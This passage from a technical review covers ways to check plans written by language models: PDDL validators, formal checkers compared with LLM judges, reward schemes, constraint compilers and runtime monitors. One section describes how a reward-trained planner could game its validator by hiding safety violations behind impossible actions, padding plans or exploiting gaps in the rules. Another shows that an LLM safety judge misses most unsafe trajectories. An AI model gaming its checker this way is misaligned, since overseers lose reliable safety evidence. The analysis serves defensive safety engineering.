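The three rounds include the first attempt, so the model had only two chances to repair a plan. It repaired 12 of 76 failed plans after training on example plans, and 7 of 52 after reinforcement learning. Based on the average numbers of rounds, ten of these 19 repairs came in the last round, so a higher limit would probably have let the model repair more plans.

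*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) also reports that feedback on the exact location of an error occasionally, but not reliably, fixes a nearly correct plan. If a repair loop reaches its limit without finding a valid plan, the task could be either difficult or impossible, so someone should test whether any plan can satisfy the constraints.

If the problem is already written in consistent PDDL, a search planner may be the better choice. Nukapotula and colleagues found that Fast Downward solved every household task in which the goal and the actions used the same vocabulary. When the vocabularies differed, for example when the goal used "heated" but the action was called "toast", it solved 44% of the household tasks and none of the Blocksworld tasks. *EvoPlan* solved 98% to 100% of both mismatched sets, because a language model first translated the goal into the domain model's terms.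 That translation needs its own check, because if it is wrong, the validator will accept plans for the wrong goal.

### A formal check or a language model as judge

Writing a domain model and formal rules takes time, so many systems ask a language model to judge the plan instead. Zhan and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in *SENTINEL*. Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a simulated household robot and could revise its behaviour for up to three rounds, using either counterexamples from a formal checker or a second Claude Opus 4.7 instance's judgment of what the robot had done. The table shows the improvements in percentage points.

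| Feedback | Task success | Safety | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal counterexamples | +11.3 | +10.8 | +14.6 |
| Language model as judge | +12.3 | +5.2 | +8.5 |

The judge was as helpful as the formal checker for completing tasks, but only about half as helpful for safety. In one task, the robot had to heat food in a microwave that had a metal spoon inside. It left the spoon there in all three rounds when given the judge's feedback, but took it out in the second round when given the formal counterexample.

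The judge correctly labelled 95% of the safe trajectories but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong part as dangerous. Its signal is a little better than Zhan and colleagues suggest when they call it essentially uncorrelated with real hazards, because it correctly identified about 17% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged only 5% of safe ones. But its approval is very weak evidence that a trajectory is safe. If 45 of 100 trajectories are unsafe and the judge calls every one it misses safe, it approves about 37 unsafe trajectories and 52 safe ones. About 42% of the trajectories it approves are then unsafe, barely less than the original 45%.

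The comparison favours the formal checker in that the safety score came from the same kind of formal rules as the counterexamples, so the judge got no credit for noticing a hazard outside those rules.

Formal checks also did better than language model judges in tests in other areas. In *OpenComputer* (2026), agents operated computer software on 120 tasks. Hard-coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of the tasks, while a language model judge matched them on 95. The checks could read the exact state of the application, but the judge had to infer it from screenshots. In *FormalJudge* (2026), formal feedback raised agents' accuracy from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from language model judges brought no improvement.

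*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for language models as critics. Earlier work by Stechly and colleagues had found that self-critique could make plans worse. Bohnet and colleagues gave the critic each action's preconditions and effects and told it to check the actions in order, so the model in effect carries out the symbolic simulation in text. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. Taking a majority vote of five critiques brought Gemini close to the results it achieved with a perfect validator. The much smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

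Bohnet and colleagues argue that no perfect validator is available for most planning tasks of interest. This is a good reason to use self-critique for a task like planning a holiday, where nobody has written a domain model. It is a weaker reason in their own experiments, because the critic needed the same PDDL description that a validator uses, and they scored the final plans with VAL. Their critic also checked only preconditions and the goal, so the experiments did not measure how well it would find safety violations.

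Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used language models to find redundant, contradictory and missing steps in 100 recordings of people doing simulated household tasks. They report that the model with the highest recall (the share of errors found) reached 90%, with 80% precision (the share of objections that were correct). The model with 100% precision found at most 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision. That is good enough for cleaning up training data, which was the purpose. For safety rules, missing one violation in nine would be a serious weakness, and these models weren't checking for hazards.

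A language model judge is still useful for flagging hazards that nobody has formalised, as long as its approval never overrides a violation found by the formal checker. If a flagged hazard turns out to be real, someone can write a new constraint for it.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

Repair doesn't change the planner, so the planner can repeat the same mistake on every new problem and need extra rounds to fix it. Training can reduce these mistakes. *Governance Records as Supervision* reuses plans that VAL accepted as training examples. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models to reason through each action's preconditions and effects, and reports that up to 94% of plans are valid. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) puts VAL inside the training loop.

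*SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa* use both example plans and rewards. In the reward stage, the model writes several plans for the same problem, the validator scores them, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. A successful plan earns 1 and a format error −1. Every other failure has a range:

| Failure | *SafeGen-LLM* | *SLoSa* |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
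| Failed precondition | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 |

The position within a range depends on progress. For violations and failed preconditions, Fan and colleagues divide the number of the first failing step by the length of a reference solution. For plans that miss the goal, they use the share of goal conditions met at the end.

Xu and colleagues measure how close the plan got to the goal before it failed. A search planner finds the length of the shortest plan from the initial state, d₀, and from the state where the plan failed, d₁. Progress is then

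(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁),

which the reward function rescales to fit the range. The drum store shows how the two schemes differ:

| Plan | Result | *SafeGen-LLM* | *SLoSa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A to bay 2, then B to bay 3 | unsafe | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| Move A out of bay 3, where it isn't | impossible | −0.45 | −0.80 |
| Move B to bay 3 and stop | goal not reached | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Move B to bay 3, then A to bay 2 | success | 1 | 1 |

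In *SLoSa*, the A-first plan gets as far as s₁, one move from the goal. So d₀ = 2, d₁ = 1 and progress is 1/3. The reward is −0.6 + 0.2 × (1/3 + 1)/2, or about −0.47.

Fan and colleagues rank a violation as worse than a failed precondition because it breaks an explicit rule. Xu and colleagues instead follow the order of the checks. They treat a plan with a failed precondition as further from a good plan because it doesn't produce a complete trajectory.

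The ranking of unsafe plans against impossible ones matters most when the model hasn't yet found a successful plan for a problem. If all its attempts are either unsafe or impossible, *SafeGen-LLM*'s rewards make the impossible plans more likely, while *SLoSa*'s make the unsafe ones more likely. *SLoSa*'s order is defensible if a checker sits between the planner and the robot, because the checker blocks both kinds of plan and the unsafe one may need fewer changes. Without a checker, *SafeGen-LLM*'s order is safer.

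### What a planner could learn to exploit

A model trained on rewards learns whatever raises its score, which may differ from what its developers wanted. The drum store shows several possibilities:

- **Hiding a violation behind an impossible action.** In *SafeGen-LLM*, putting an impossible action before A's move changes the result from a safety violation to a failed precondition, and the reward rises from −0.75 to −0.45. In *SLoSa*, the same change lowers the reward.
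- **Adding harmless steps.** If A visits the scale before joining B in bay 2, the violation comes at step 2 instead of step 1. *SafeGen-LLM*'s reward rises from −0.75 to −0.60. *SLoSa*'s stays the same, because the detour brings the drums no closer to the goal.
- **Stopping early.** Both schemes give a safe, unfinished plan more than an unsafe one. This is usually the right preference, but a model could learn to give up on hard problems.
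- **Using a gap in the rules.** If the drum rule refers to a fact that no action changes, the A-first plan earns the full reward of 1.

The published results show little sign of the first three. Both failed preconditions and safety violations became rarer overall in the reward stage of *SafeGen-LLM*. In *SLoSa*, the share of plans that missed the goal rose from 5.5% to 7.5% for Llama-8B but stayed the same for Qwen3-4B and fell for Qwen3-14B. A gap in the rules wouldn't show up in these figures, because the validator that gives the rewards also measures the results, so developers should test the constraints before training starts.

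Training also doesn't remove the need for a check. The best model in *SLoSa* still failed on 24% of test problems. *SafeGen-LLM* used small problems for training and testing, such as rearranging three to six blocks, so its high success rates may not carry over to larger ones.

### Building the constraint into the search

A search planner can take safety constraints into account while it builds a plan. Some planners read PDDL3 directly. For others, a compiler can translate the problem into one without constraints. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents such a compiler, TCORE, and proves that the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

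Once a partial plan violates an "always", "at-most-once" or "sometime-before" constraint, no later action can undo the violation, so the search can discard that plan immediately. TCORE treats "sometime" and "sometime-after" constraints as intermediate goals, because a partial plan that hasn't met them yet may still do so.

The compiler uses regression, the backwards calculation that earlier traced a meeting of the drums after move(A, 1, 2) to B already being in bay 2. For the drum rule, it therefore gives this move the precondition that B is not in bay 2. It does this for every action that could break the rule and leaves the others alone. The full translation is:

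| Constraint | Block an action if | Record | Extra goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ would be false afterwards | – | – |
| at-most-once φ | φ is false now, has been true before, and would become true again | whether φ has been true | – |
| sometime-before φ ψ | φ would be true afterwards and ψ has never been true | whether ψ has been true | – |
| sometime φ | – | whether φ has been true | φ has been true |
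| sometime-after φ ψ | – | whether φ still needs a later ψ | nothing outstanding |

Suppose the store has the drum rule and also requires every drum to visit the scale at some point. The new precondition blocks move(A, 1, 2) as a first step, so the planner never explores any plan that begins with it. The planner can start by moving B to bay 3 even though neither drum has been on the scale, but the extra goals keep it from finishing until both have been there. These goals also help guide the search, because its heuristic can estimate how many goals remain.

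Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Combined with the planner LAMA, it solved 311. The best of the other methods, another compiler that handles full temporal logic, solved 235, and OPTIC, a planner that reads PDDL3 directly, solved 228. TCORE did worse than the other compiler in one domain, where it solved 22 of 98 problems against 58. TCORE has to write out every action for every combination of objects before it can translate the constraints, and it often failed to finish this step in that domain. All the test problems came from existing plans that met the constraints, so the tests didn't measure how well these methods recognise impossible problems.

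A later compiler by Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, described in *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3*, also handles limits on quantities. If a drum must always contain more than 10 litres and an action draws off 2, the compiler adds a precondition to that action that the drum contains more than 12 litres. The compiler solved 351 of 512 problems and OPTIC solved 71, but OPTIC couldn't read the goals in one domain of 192 problems. On the other 320 problems, the compiler solved 190 and OPTIC solved 71. The compiler measures time in plan steps, so "within 7" means within seven steps, however long each step takes. Safety deadlines in minutes need a planner that handles durations.

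The translated problem can also serve as a checker. *LexiCon* simulates language models' plans on it, and any plan that is valid in the translated problem satisfies all the original constraints. But a violation then looks like an ordinary failed precondition, as it does with any rule written as a precondition.

A separate check is still useful after the constraints are built in, because compilers and planners have bugs. Fan and colleagues created their training data by solving the constrained problems with OPTIC, and they still ran every solution through VAL.

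### Looking for unsafe plans in the domain model

If people have written a safety rule into the actions' preconditions by hand, they need to know whether they missed one. Checking plans one by one may never reveal the gap. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, describe a way to search for it. They ask a planner for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the safety rule on the way. For the drums, the ordinary goal stays in place and the problem file contains the opposite of the safety constraint:

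```
(:constraints
  (sometime (exists (?x - bay)
    (and (in A ?x) (in B ?x)))))
```

With the original move action, the planner can return the A-first plan, which proves that the domain model allows an unsafe solution. Once every move has the right precondition, a complete search finds no unsafe plan. If someone later adds a delivery action without this precondition, running the search again may expose the mistake.

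The search has to include the goal because many unsafe action sequences are not plans that a planner would return. Shrinah and Eder illustrate this with a diver who has to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses one tank of oxygen. The diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. They ran four searches:

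| What the search looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| any unsafe state | the diver swims in with one tank and can't get back |
| an unsafe state and a photograph | the diver takes the photograph but can't get back |
| an unsafe state and the full goal, in any order | a safe dive, followed by a second dive that leaves the diver stranded |
| an unsafe state before the full goal | nothing |

They treat the first three results as false alarms, since a planner with the full goal would not return a plan that strands a diver and would stop after the first successful dive. Designers who try to remove such results may restrict the model unnecessarily and block useful plans. The fourth search proves that the model is safe for this starting state and goal.

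Whether the other results are false alarms depends on how the system uses its plans. An agent that chooses one action at a time can leave the diver stranded without ever having a complete plan, so the search for any unsafe state is the right one for that agent. A language model may also write a plan that continues after reaching the goal, so the system should cut the plan off at the first state that satisfies the goal or check the remaining actions separately.

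The proof covers one starting state and one goal at a time, so a store with many possible jobs needs many searches, each run to completion. In Shrinah and Eder's tests with the model checker Spin, including the goal reduced the number of states to examine when no unsafe plan existed, because the search could stop wherever it reached the goal. Including the goal increased the number when an unsafe state came early, because the search had to continue until it also found a way to the goal.

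## What a passed check does not prove

When a validator accepts a plan, it establishes one precise statement. In this domain model, from this initial state, every action in this plan can be executed in turn, and the resulting states satisfy these constraints and this goal. Leaving out the goal, with D for the domain model, s₀ for the initial state, π for the plan and C for the constraints, the safety part is

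trajectory(D, s₀, π) ⊨ C,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". All four symbols stand for things that a person or a program wrote down. The store manager wants to know something else, namely whether two real drums will ever stand side by side. The formula answers that question only if:

- the store really starts in s₀
- the real actions do what D describes
- C covers the hazards
- nothing dangerous happens between one state and the next
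- the forklift carries out the plan as written
- the validator has no bug that affects the result.

Xu and colleagues define safety in *SLoSa* only as compliance with the formal specification. Their evaluation doesn't cover perception errors, movement failures or physical risks outside the model.

### Wrong or missing effects

Suppose drum A is in bay 1, drum B is in bay 2, and the only goal is to empty bay 1. The domain modeler forgets to include the effect of the move action that makes in(d, y) true. The plan is the single action move(A, 1, 2).

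| | Correct model | Model with the missing effect |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | in(A, 1), in(B, 2) | in(A, 1), in(B, 2) |
| s₁ | in(A, 2), in(B, 2) | in(B, 2) |
| Drums share a bay? | **yes** | no |
| Bay 1 empty? | yes | yes |
| Result | rejected | passed |

In the faulty model, drum A vanishes when it leaves bay 1. The plan passes, and the real forklift puts A next to B.

With the earlier goal of A in bay 2 and B in bay 3, someone would have noticed this mistake immediately, because no plan could make in(A, 2) true. People tend to find errors that make good plans fail, since somebody is waiting for the plan. An error that removes a hazard from the model doesn't make good plans fail, so it is more likely to go unnoticed.

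Consistency rules catch some of these errors. The condition ONE, which requires each drum to be in exactly one place, is easy to add as an invariant, and it fails in the faulty s₁ because A is nowhere. Another safeguard is to compare the model with records of real actions. A log of a single drum move would record the drum arriving somewhere, which the faulty model doesn't predict.

Neither safeguard helps with a fact nobody thought to include. Suppose drum A leaves a residue on the floor that reacts with the contents of B. A plan that takes A out of bay 2 and then puts B there satisfies both the drum rule and ONE. The residue won't appear in the logs either, unless somebody measured it. A chemist has to point out the problem before anyone can add a fact for it, like the contamination facts in *SIMMER*.

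The initial state can be wrong even if every effect is right. In Xu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, a vision-language model produced the PDDL3 problem from an image of the starting arrangement of blocks, an image of the goal, and a written description of the safety rules. If the model had confused two blocks, the validator would have checked the plan against the wrong stack. A person can compare the extracted state with the scene before the arm moves, or a second sensor can confirm the facts that the safety constraints depend on.

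### Hazards nobody wrote down

If a third drum also reacts with A, but the only constraint concerns A and B, a plan that puts the third drum next to A passes. A mistranslated constraint can also let an unsafe plan pass. In both cases the validator works correctly, and the mistake may not show until there is an accident or a near miss.

One way to reduce such gaps is to write rules about kinds of object instead of individual objects. For *SENTINEL*, Zhan and colleagues built a database that labels objects with properties such as "liquid", "dangerous appliance" or "sophisticated electronics". Experts wrote rules for these properties, for example that liquids must not be next to sophisticated electronics. A program then turned them into specific rules for the objects in each scene. In a store that works this way, a new drum gets every relevant rule as soon as someone labels its contents. The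 system should refuse to plan with unlabelled drums, because they get no rules.

Another way is to learn rules from recorded behaviour. Nukapotula and colleagues derived 17 conditions, such as keeping a clearance of at least 0.48 metres, from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. The recordings contained only acceptable driving, so the researchers made bad examples by altering them, for instance by increasing the speed.

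The researchers then tested the learned constraint on simulated robots that had moved without it. It flagged 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and raised a false alarm in 22% of 2,599 periods without contact. So nearly half of the contacts happened while the robot's motion satisfied the constraint. The result also depended on which hazards the researchers had thought of. When they left out all altered recordings about crowd density, the constraint kept only 4% of the detection those recordings had added.

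### Danger inside a single action

A plan can pass the check and still be dangerous, even if the model's effects and constraints are right. Suppose the three bays are in a row, and the only way from bay 1 to bay 3 is through bay 2. The plan is move(A, 1, 3). A is in bay 1 in s₀ and in bay 3 in s₁, and B is in bay 2 in both. Both states are safe, so the plan passes, but the forklift carries A past B during the move.

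Allowing moves only between neighbouring bays fixes this. The plan then becomes move(A, 1, 2) followed by move(A, 2, 3), and the checker finds both drums in bay 2 after the first move. A timed model can keep the single move if the move has an "over all" condition that no reactive drum is in bay 2 while A passes through.

Splitting actions into smaller ones makes plans longer and still leaves gaps between the states that are checked. Recording which bay each drum is in may be detailed enough if the drums react only when they touch, but the model needs distances if vapour from one can reach the other across an aisle. Whoever writes a constraint should check whether the condition it forbids could begin and end within one action.

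Some household hazards in *SENTINEL* depend on details that its symbolic plans leave out. A plan may include putting a lit candle on a table, but not the coordinates that determine whether the candle is too close to some paper. Simulators with physics also have gaps. Zhan and colleagues left out rules with time limits because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough, and they mention heat exposure as another effect that needs more detailed physics.

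### What SENTINEL found during execution

Zhan and colleagues looked for these hazards by having models control robots in AI2-THOR, a household simulator in which objects have positions and interact physically. They used 211 scenes, with 120 short tasks and 91 long ones. In the long tasks, they placed hazards along the robot's path or at its destination. The models wrote intermediate goals, turned them into actions, and tried each task five times.

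A language model may choose different actions each time it gets the same task, so the researchers merged the runs into a tree. Runs share a path while they pass through the same states and branch where they differ. Suppose a model attempts the drum task five times, moving B first in four runs and A first in one. The tree has two branches from the initial state, one of which contains the state with both drums in bay 2.

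The rules for the tree use *computation tree logic*, which adds "on every path" (A) and "on some path" (E) to the temporal operators. The drum rule becomes AG ¬together, which means the drums are never together on any path. The checker works backwards from the ends of the branches, marking a state as good if the drums are apart there and every state that follows it is good. Here the initial state fails, and the checker returns the A-first branch as a counterexample. This was faster than checking each run separately because states shared between runs need to be checked only once.

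A check of "every path" covers only the runs that someone sampled. If a model chooses an unsafe order 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five independent runs will all miss it, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee. They considered an exhaustive check infeasible because a realistic household has too many states, camera images have no practical symbolic form, and nobody has a usable probability model of a language model's outputs.

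The next table puts the execution results next to the VirtualHome plan results given earlier. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plans safe and successful | Executions safe and successful | Unsafe among successful plans | Unsafe among successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 51.7 | 3.7 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7 | 41.2 | 0.6 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 79.9 |
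| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.8 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 72.6 |

Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to execution details. A model may give coordinates that send the robot along an unsafe path, and the program that moves the robot usually has no safety check. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of figures come from different simulators, tasks and rules, and the AI2-THOR scenes were built around hazards. GPT-5.5's 35-point drop therefore does not measure the share of safe plans that became unsafe during execution. Measuring that share would require checking a set of plans symbolically, executing the accepted ones, and counting how many broke a rule.

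A comparison within AI2-THOR avoids some of these problems. In one setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the robot's actions in advance from a text description. In the other, it also received a camera image after each action and then chose the next. Task completion was slightly lower in the second setup, falling from 58.0% to 51.5%, but the share of safe runs rose from 30.7% to 55.1%, and the share that were both safe and successful rose from 15.2% to 28.8%. The test doesn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of choosing one action at a time.

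### When a real robot carries out the plan

Xu and colleagues' robot-arm trials separate the symbolic check from physical execution more clearly, because the arm attempted only plans that had passed the check. The researchers ran 30 trials with the fully trained planner and 30 with a version trained only on example plans.

| | Trained on example plans | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 17 | 19 |
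| Completed by the arm | 13 | 14 |
| Failed physically | 4 | 5 |

The arm completed 13 of 17 accepted plans in one case and 14 of 19 with the fully trained planner, so about a quarter failed in each. The difference between the two rates is well within chance. With 19 plans, the 95% confidence interval for the fully trained planner's completion rate runs from about 51% to 88%. Further training of the planner could not have made the arm more precise.

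The two causes of failure, limited reach and imprecise placement, need different remedies. A height limit in the domain model would have let the validator reject plans for stacks too tall for the arm to reach. But the model has no measure of precision, so the validator couldn't have predicted a badly placed block.

Once a block falls, the real scene no longer matches the simulated trajectory, so the passed check doesn't apply to the remaining actions. The controller should confirm each placement before it continues and request a new plan if a block is in the wrong place.

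These were failures to complete the task, and Xu and colleagues don't count them as violations of the safety constraints. But the same physical error could be dangerous with other objects. For example, a forklift could drop a drum even while following a plan that keeps two drums in separate bays throughout.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a safe and an unsafe plan on a real tabletop arm. The task was to heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The safe plan removed the can first, while the unsafe plan started heating with the can still inside. The unsafe plan produced the same forbidden combination of facts on the real table as in the simulator. The team takes this only as evidence that the symbolic rule describes a recognisable real situation, not as a test of how well simulated movements carry over to hardware.

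### Mistakes in the validator

A validator can have bugs that make it accept a wrong plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich showed this for VAL in their 2018 paper, *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*. Their example has objects called OA, OB, O and AOB. If an action requires (P OA OB) and the state contains only (P O AOB), VAL treats the precondition as satisfied. Both read POAOB without the spaces, which suggests that VAL confused the names after joining them.

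Ordinary names could cause the same problem. Suppose a store has drums called A and A1, and bays called 2 and 12. Without spaces, "in A1 2" and "in A 12" both become inA12. The validator might then accept a plan that moves A1 out of bay 2 when A1 isn't there. Names such as drum-a1 and bay-2 avoid this particular confusion. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs they found, so newer versions of VAL may not have them.

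They also found several errors of other kinds:

- VAL crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions.
- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions.
- *INVAL* never finished if type checking was on and the types were defined in a circle.

These errors waste time, but they don't cause an unsafe plan to pass. Apart from the crashes, none of the bugs appeared on the competition problems. Agreement between two validators on standard benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that both are correct.

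Some disagreements between validators come from ambiguities in PDDL, not from the validators' code. For example, PDDL allows a type to have "either" of two other types as its parent. If solvent drums are declared as "either flammable or corrosive", it isn't clear whether a rule about all flammable drums applies to them. Validators interpret such declarations differently, so safety rules should not depend on them.

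### Validators with machine-checked proofs

Abdulaziz and Lammich built a validator that comes with a proof of its correctness. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a small core checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their work had four stages:

1. They wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan. It takes 50 lines, whereas the corresponding code takes 163 lines in *INVAL* and 224 in VAL.
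2. They proved that the definition behaves sensibly. For example, executing a well-formed plan never produces a fact about an undeclared object.
3. They wrote a faster algorithm and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition.
4. Isabelle generated a working program from the algorithm.

The resulting check is fast enough for ordinary use. In one competition domain, its slowest run took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for VAL and 51 seconds for INVAL.

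The proof doesn't cover the parser, which turns the PDDL files into the form that the algorithm uses. If the parser dropped a "not", the proven algorithm would correctly check a different problem from the one in the files. People also have to check that the 50-line definition matches the intended meaning of PDDL, though this is easier than reviewing a whole validator.

In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) extended this approach to actions with durations. They gave a simpler definition of a valid plan, without Fox and Long's test points between happenings, and proved it equivalent to a version close to the original. Their validator agreed with VAL on every test case and, though slower, never took more than a second.

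VAL needs the user to set a minimum gap between actions that interfere with each other, and rejects valid plans if the value is too large. The verified validator instead calculates with exact fractions and accepts any gap greater than zero. This is mathematically cleaner, but a plan can then pass with a gap of a millionth of a second, which no forklift could keep to. Such plans still need the tests with shifted times.

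Neither validator lists PDDL3 trajectory constraints among its supported features, so their proofs don't cover a rule written with "always". One solution is to write the rule as a precondition. The validator for untimed plans supports "not", "or" and equality, which is enough for the drum rule:

```
:precondition (and (in ?d ?x)
  (or (not (= ?d A)) (not (in B ?y)))
  (or (not (= ?d B)) (not (in A ?y))))
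```

The second line blocks A from entering a bay that contains B, and the third blocks B from entering a bay that contains A. As with any precondition rule, someone still has to check the starting state and every other action that could bring the drums together. Ordering constraints also need memory facts, which record what has already happened. The translation from constraint to precondition is then the step without a machine-checked proof.

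Verified tools may also help show that a domain model allows no unsafe plan. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2026) translate a timed planning problem into a network of automata with clocks. A model checker searches the network, and a separate verified program confirms its finding that no solution exists. The translation also has a machine-checked proof.

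If the goal in such a problem is the hazard, for example both drums in bay 2, a confirmed result would mean that no plan ends in that state. A plan could still pass through the hazard while an action is running, because every action has to finish before the goal is tested. To cover this case, the modeller could add an action that is possible only while both drums are in bay 2 and that makes a memory fact true, then use that fact as the goal. The method doesn't allow two copies of the same action to overlap, and the certificate of unsolvability is exponentially long in the worst case. Like every other result here, a confirmed result would apply to the model and not directly to the store.

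### What a runtime monitor adds

A runtime monitor can use information that didn't exist when the validator checked the plan. Before the forklift takes A into bay 2, for instance, a camera can check whether B has left. This check catches a wrong initial state, a missing effect or a failed earlier move, as long as the sensors detect the relevant facts. It doesn't catch a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for. In the *SOTERIA* experiments, most of the improvement in rule-following came from the monitor.

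Nukapotula and colleagues combine three checks in *EvoPlan*. VAL checks the symbolic plan. Before each action, a second program compares the robot's planned path with learned rules about speed and distance. As the robot moves, a monitor compares its measured path with the same rules, and a violation can trigger a new path or plan.

This system ran five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians. Four had no collisions. In the fifth, a dense group of people kept the robot from finding an acceptable new plan in time, and it hit someone. In a separate test of different crowd sizes, runs with 10 pedestrians had no collisions, and runs with 50 averaged about 2.5.

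They also used the learned rules to override the actions of other controllers. Before each action, a program predicted the next five steps. If the predicted steps broke a rule and a person or vehicle was close, the program chose a safer action. For one navigation controller, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5%, and for another from 30.1% to 5.2%. The share that reached the destination changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The program prevented many collisions without making the robot much less useful, but many collisions remained.

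A passed check does not prove that the robot can react in time. On a real robot, the system took a median of 0.22 seconds after a distance violation to issue a new navigation command, and 18 seconds to produce a new valid plan. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 30 centimetres in the first interval and 25 metres in the second. Replanning is too slow to avoid someone who steps in front of the robot, so the navigation command has to do that without a new plan. The monitor in these runs was a simple distance rule, not the learned constraint.

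When the monitor blocks an action, the system needs a safe fallback, just as it does when the validator rejects a plan. The validator can check the fallback in advance by treating "blocked here" as another branch of the plan, for example one in which the forklift waits outside bay 2 with A on its forks.

### How engineers checked an AI-planned Mars drive

NASA's Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet on 8 and 10 December 2025, following a plan that had gone through several kinds of check. According to NASA, Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data and produced a route as a series of waypoints. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can stop it when it is about to hit something. A mistake can end a mission, as when the Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009.

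Before sending the commands, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

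The replica is much more detailed than a symbolic simulation. A symbolic plan might contain only the action drive(waypoint 1, waypoint 2), with nothing about the ground in between. The replica can follow the rover's position along the way, so it can catch some dangers that arise during a single action. But its predictions still depend on what the engineers know about the terrain.

The one route change that Anthropic describes came from the engineers' review. The engineers had ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. A reviewer with a different source of information can find a problem that more simulation with the same data might miss.

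During the drive, the rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints. Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, and NASA's map of the second drive shows the actual path very close to the planned one. Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often a dangerous route would pass these checks.
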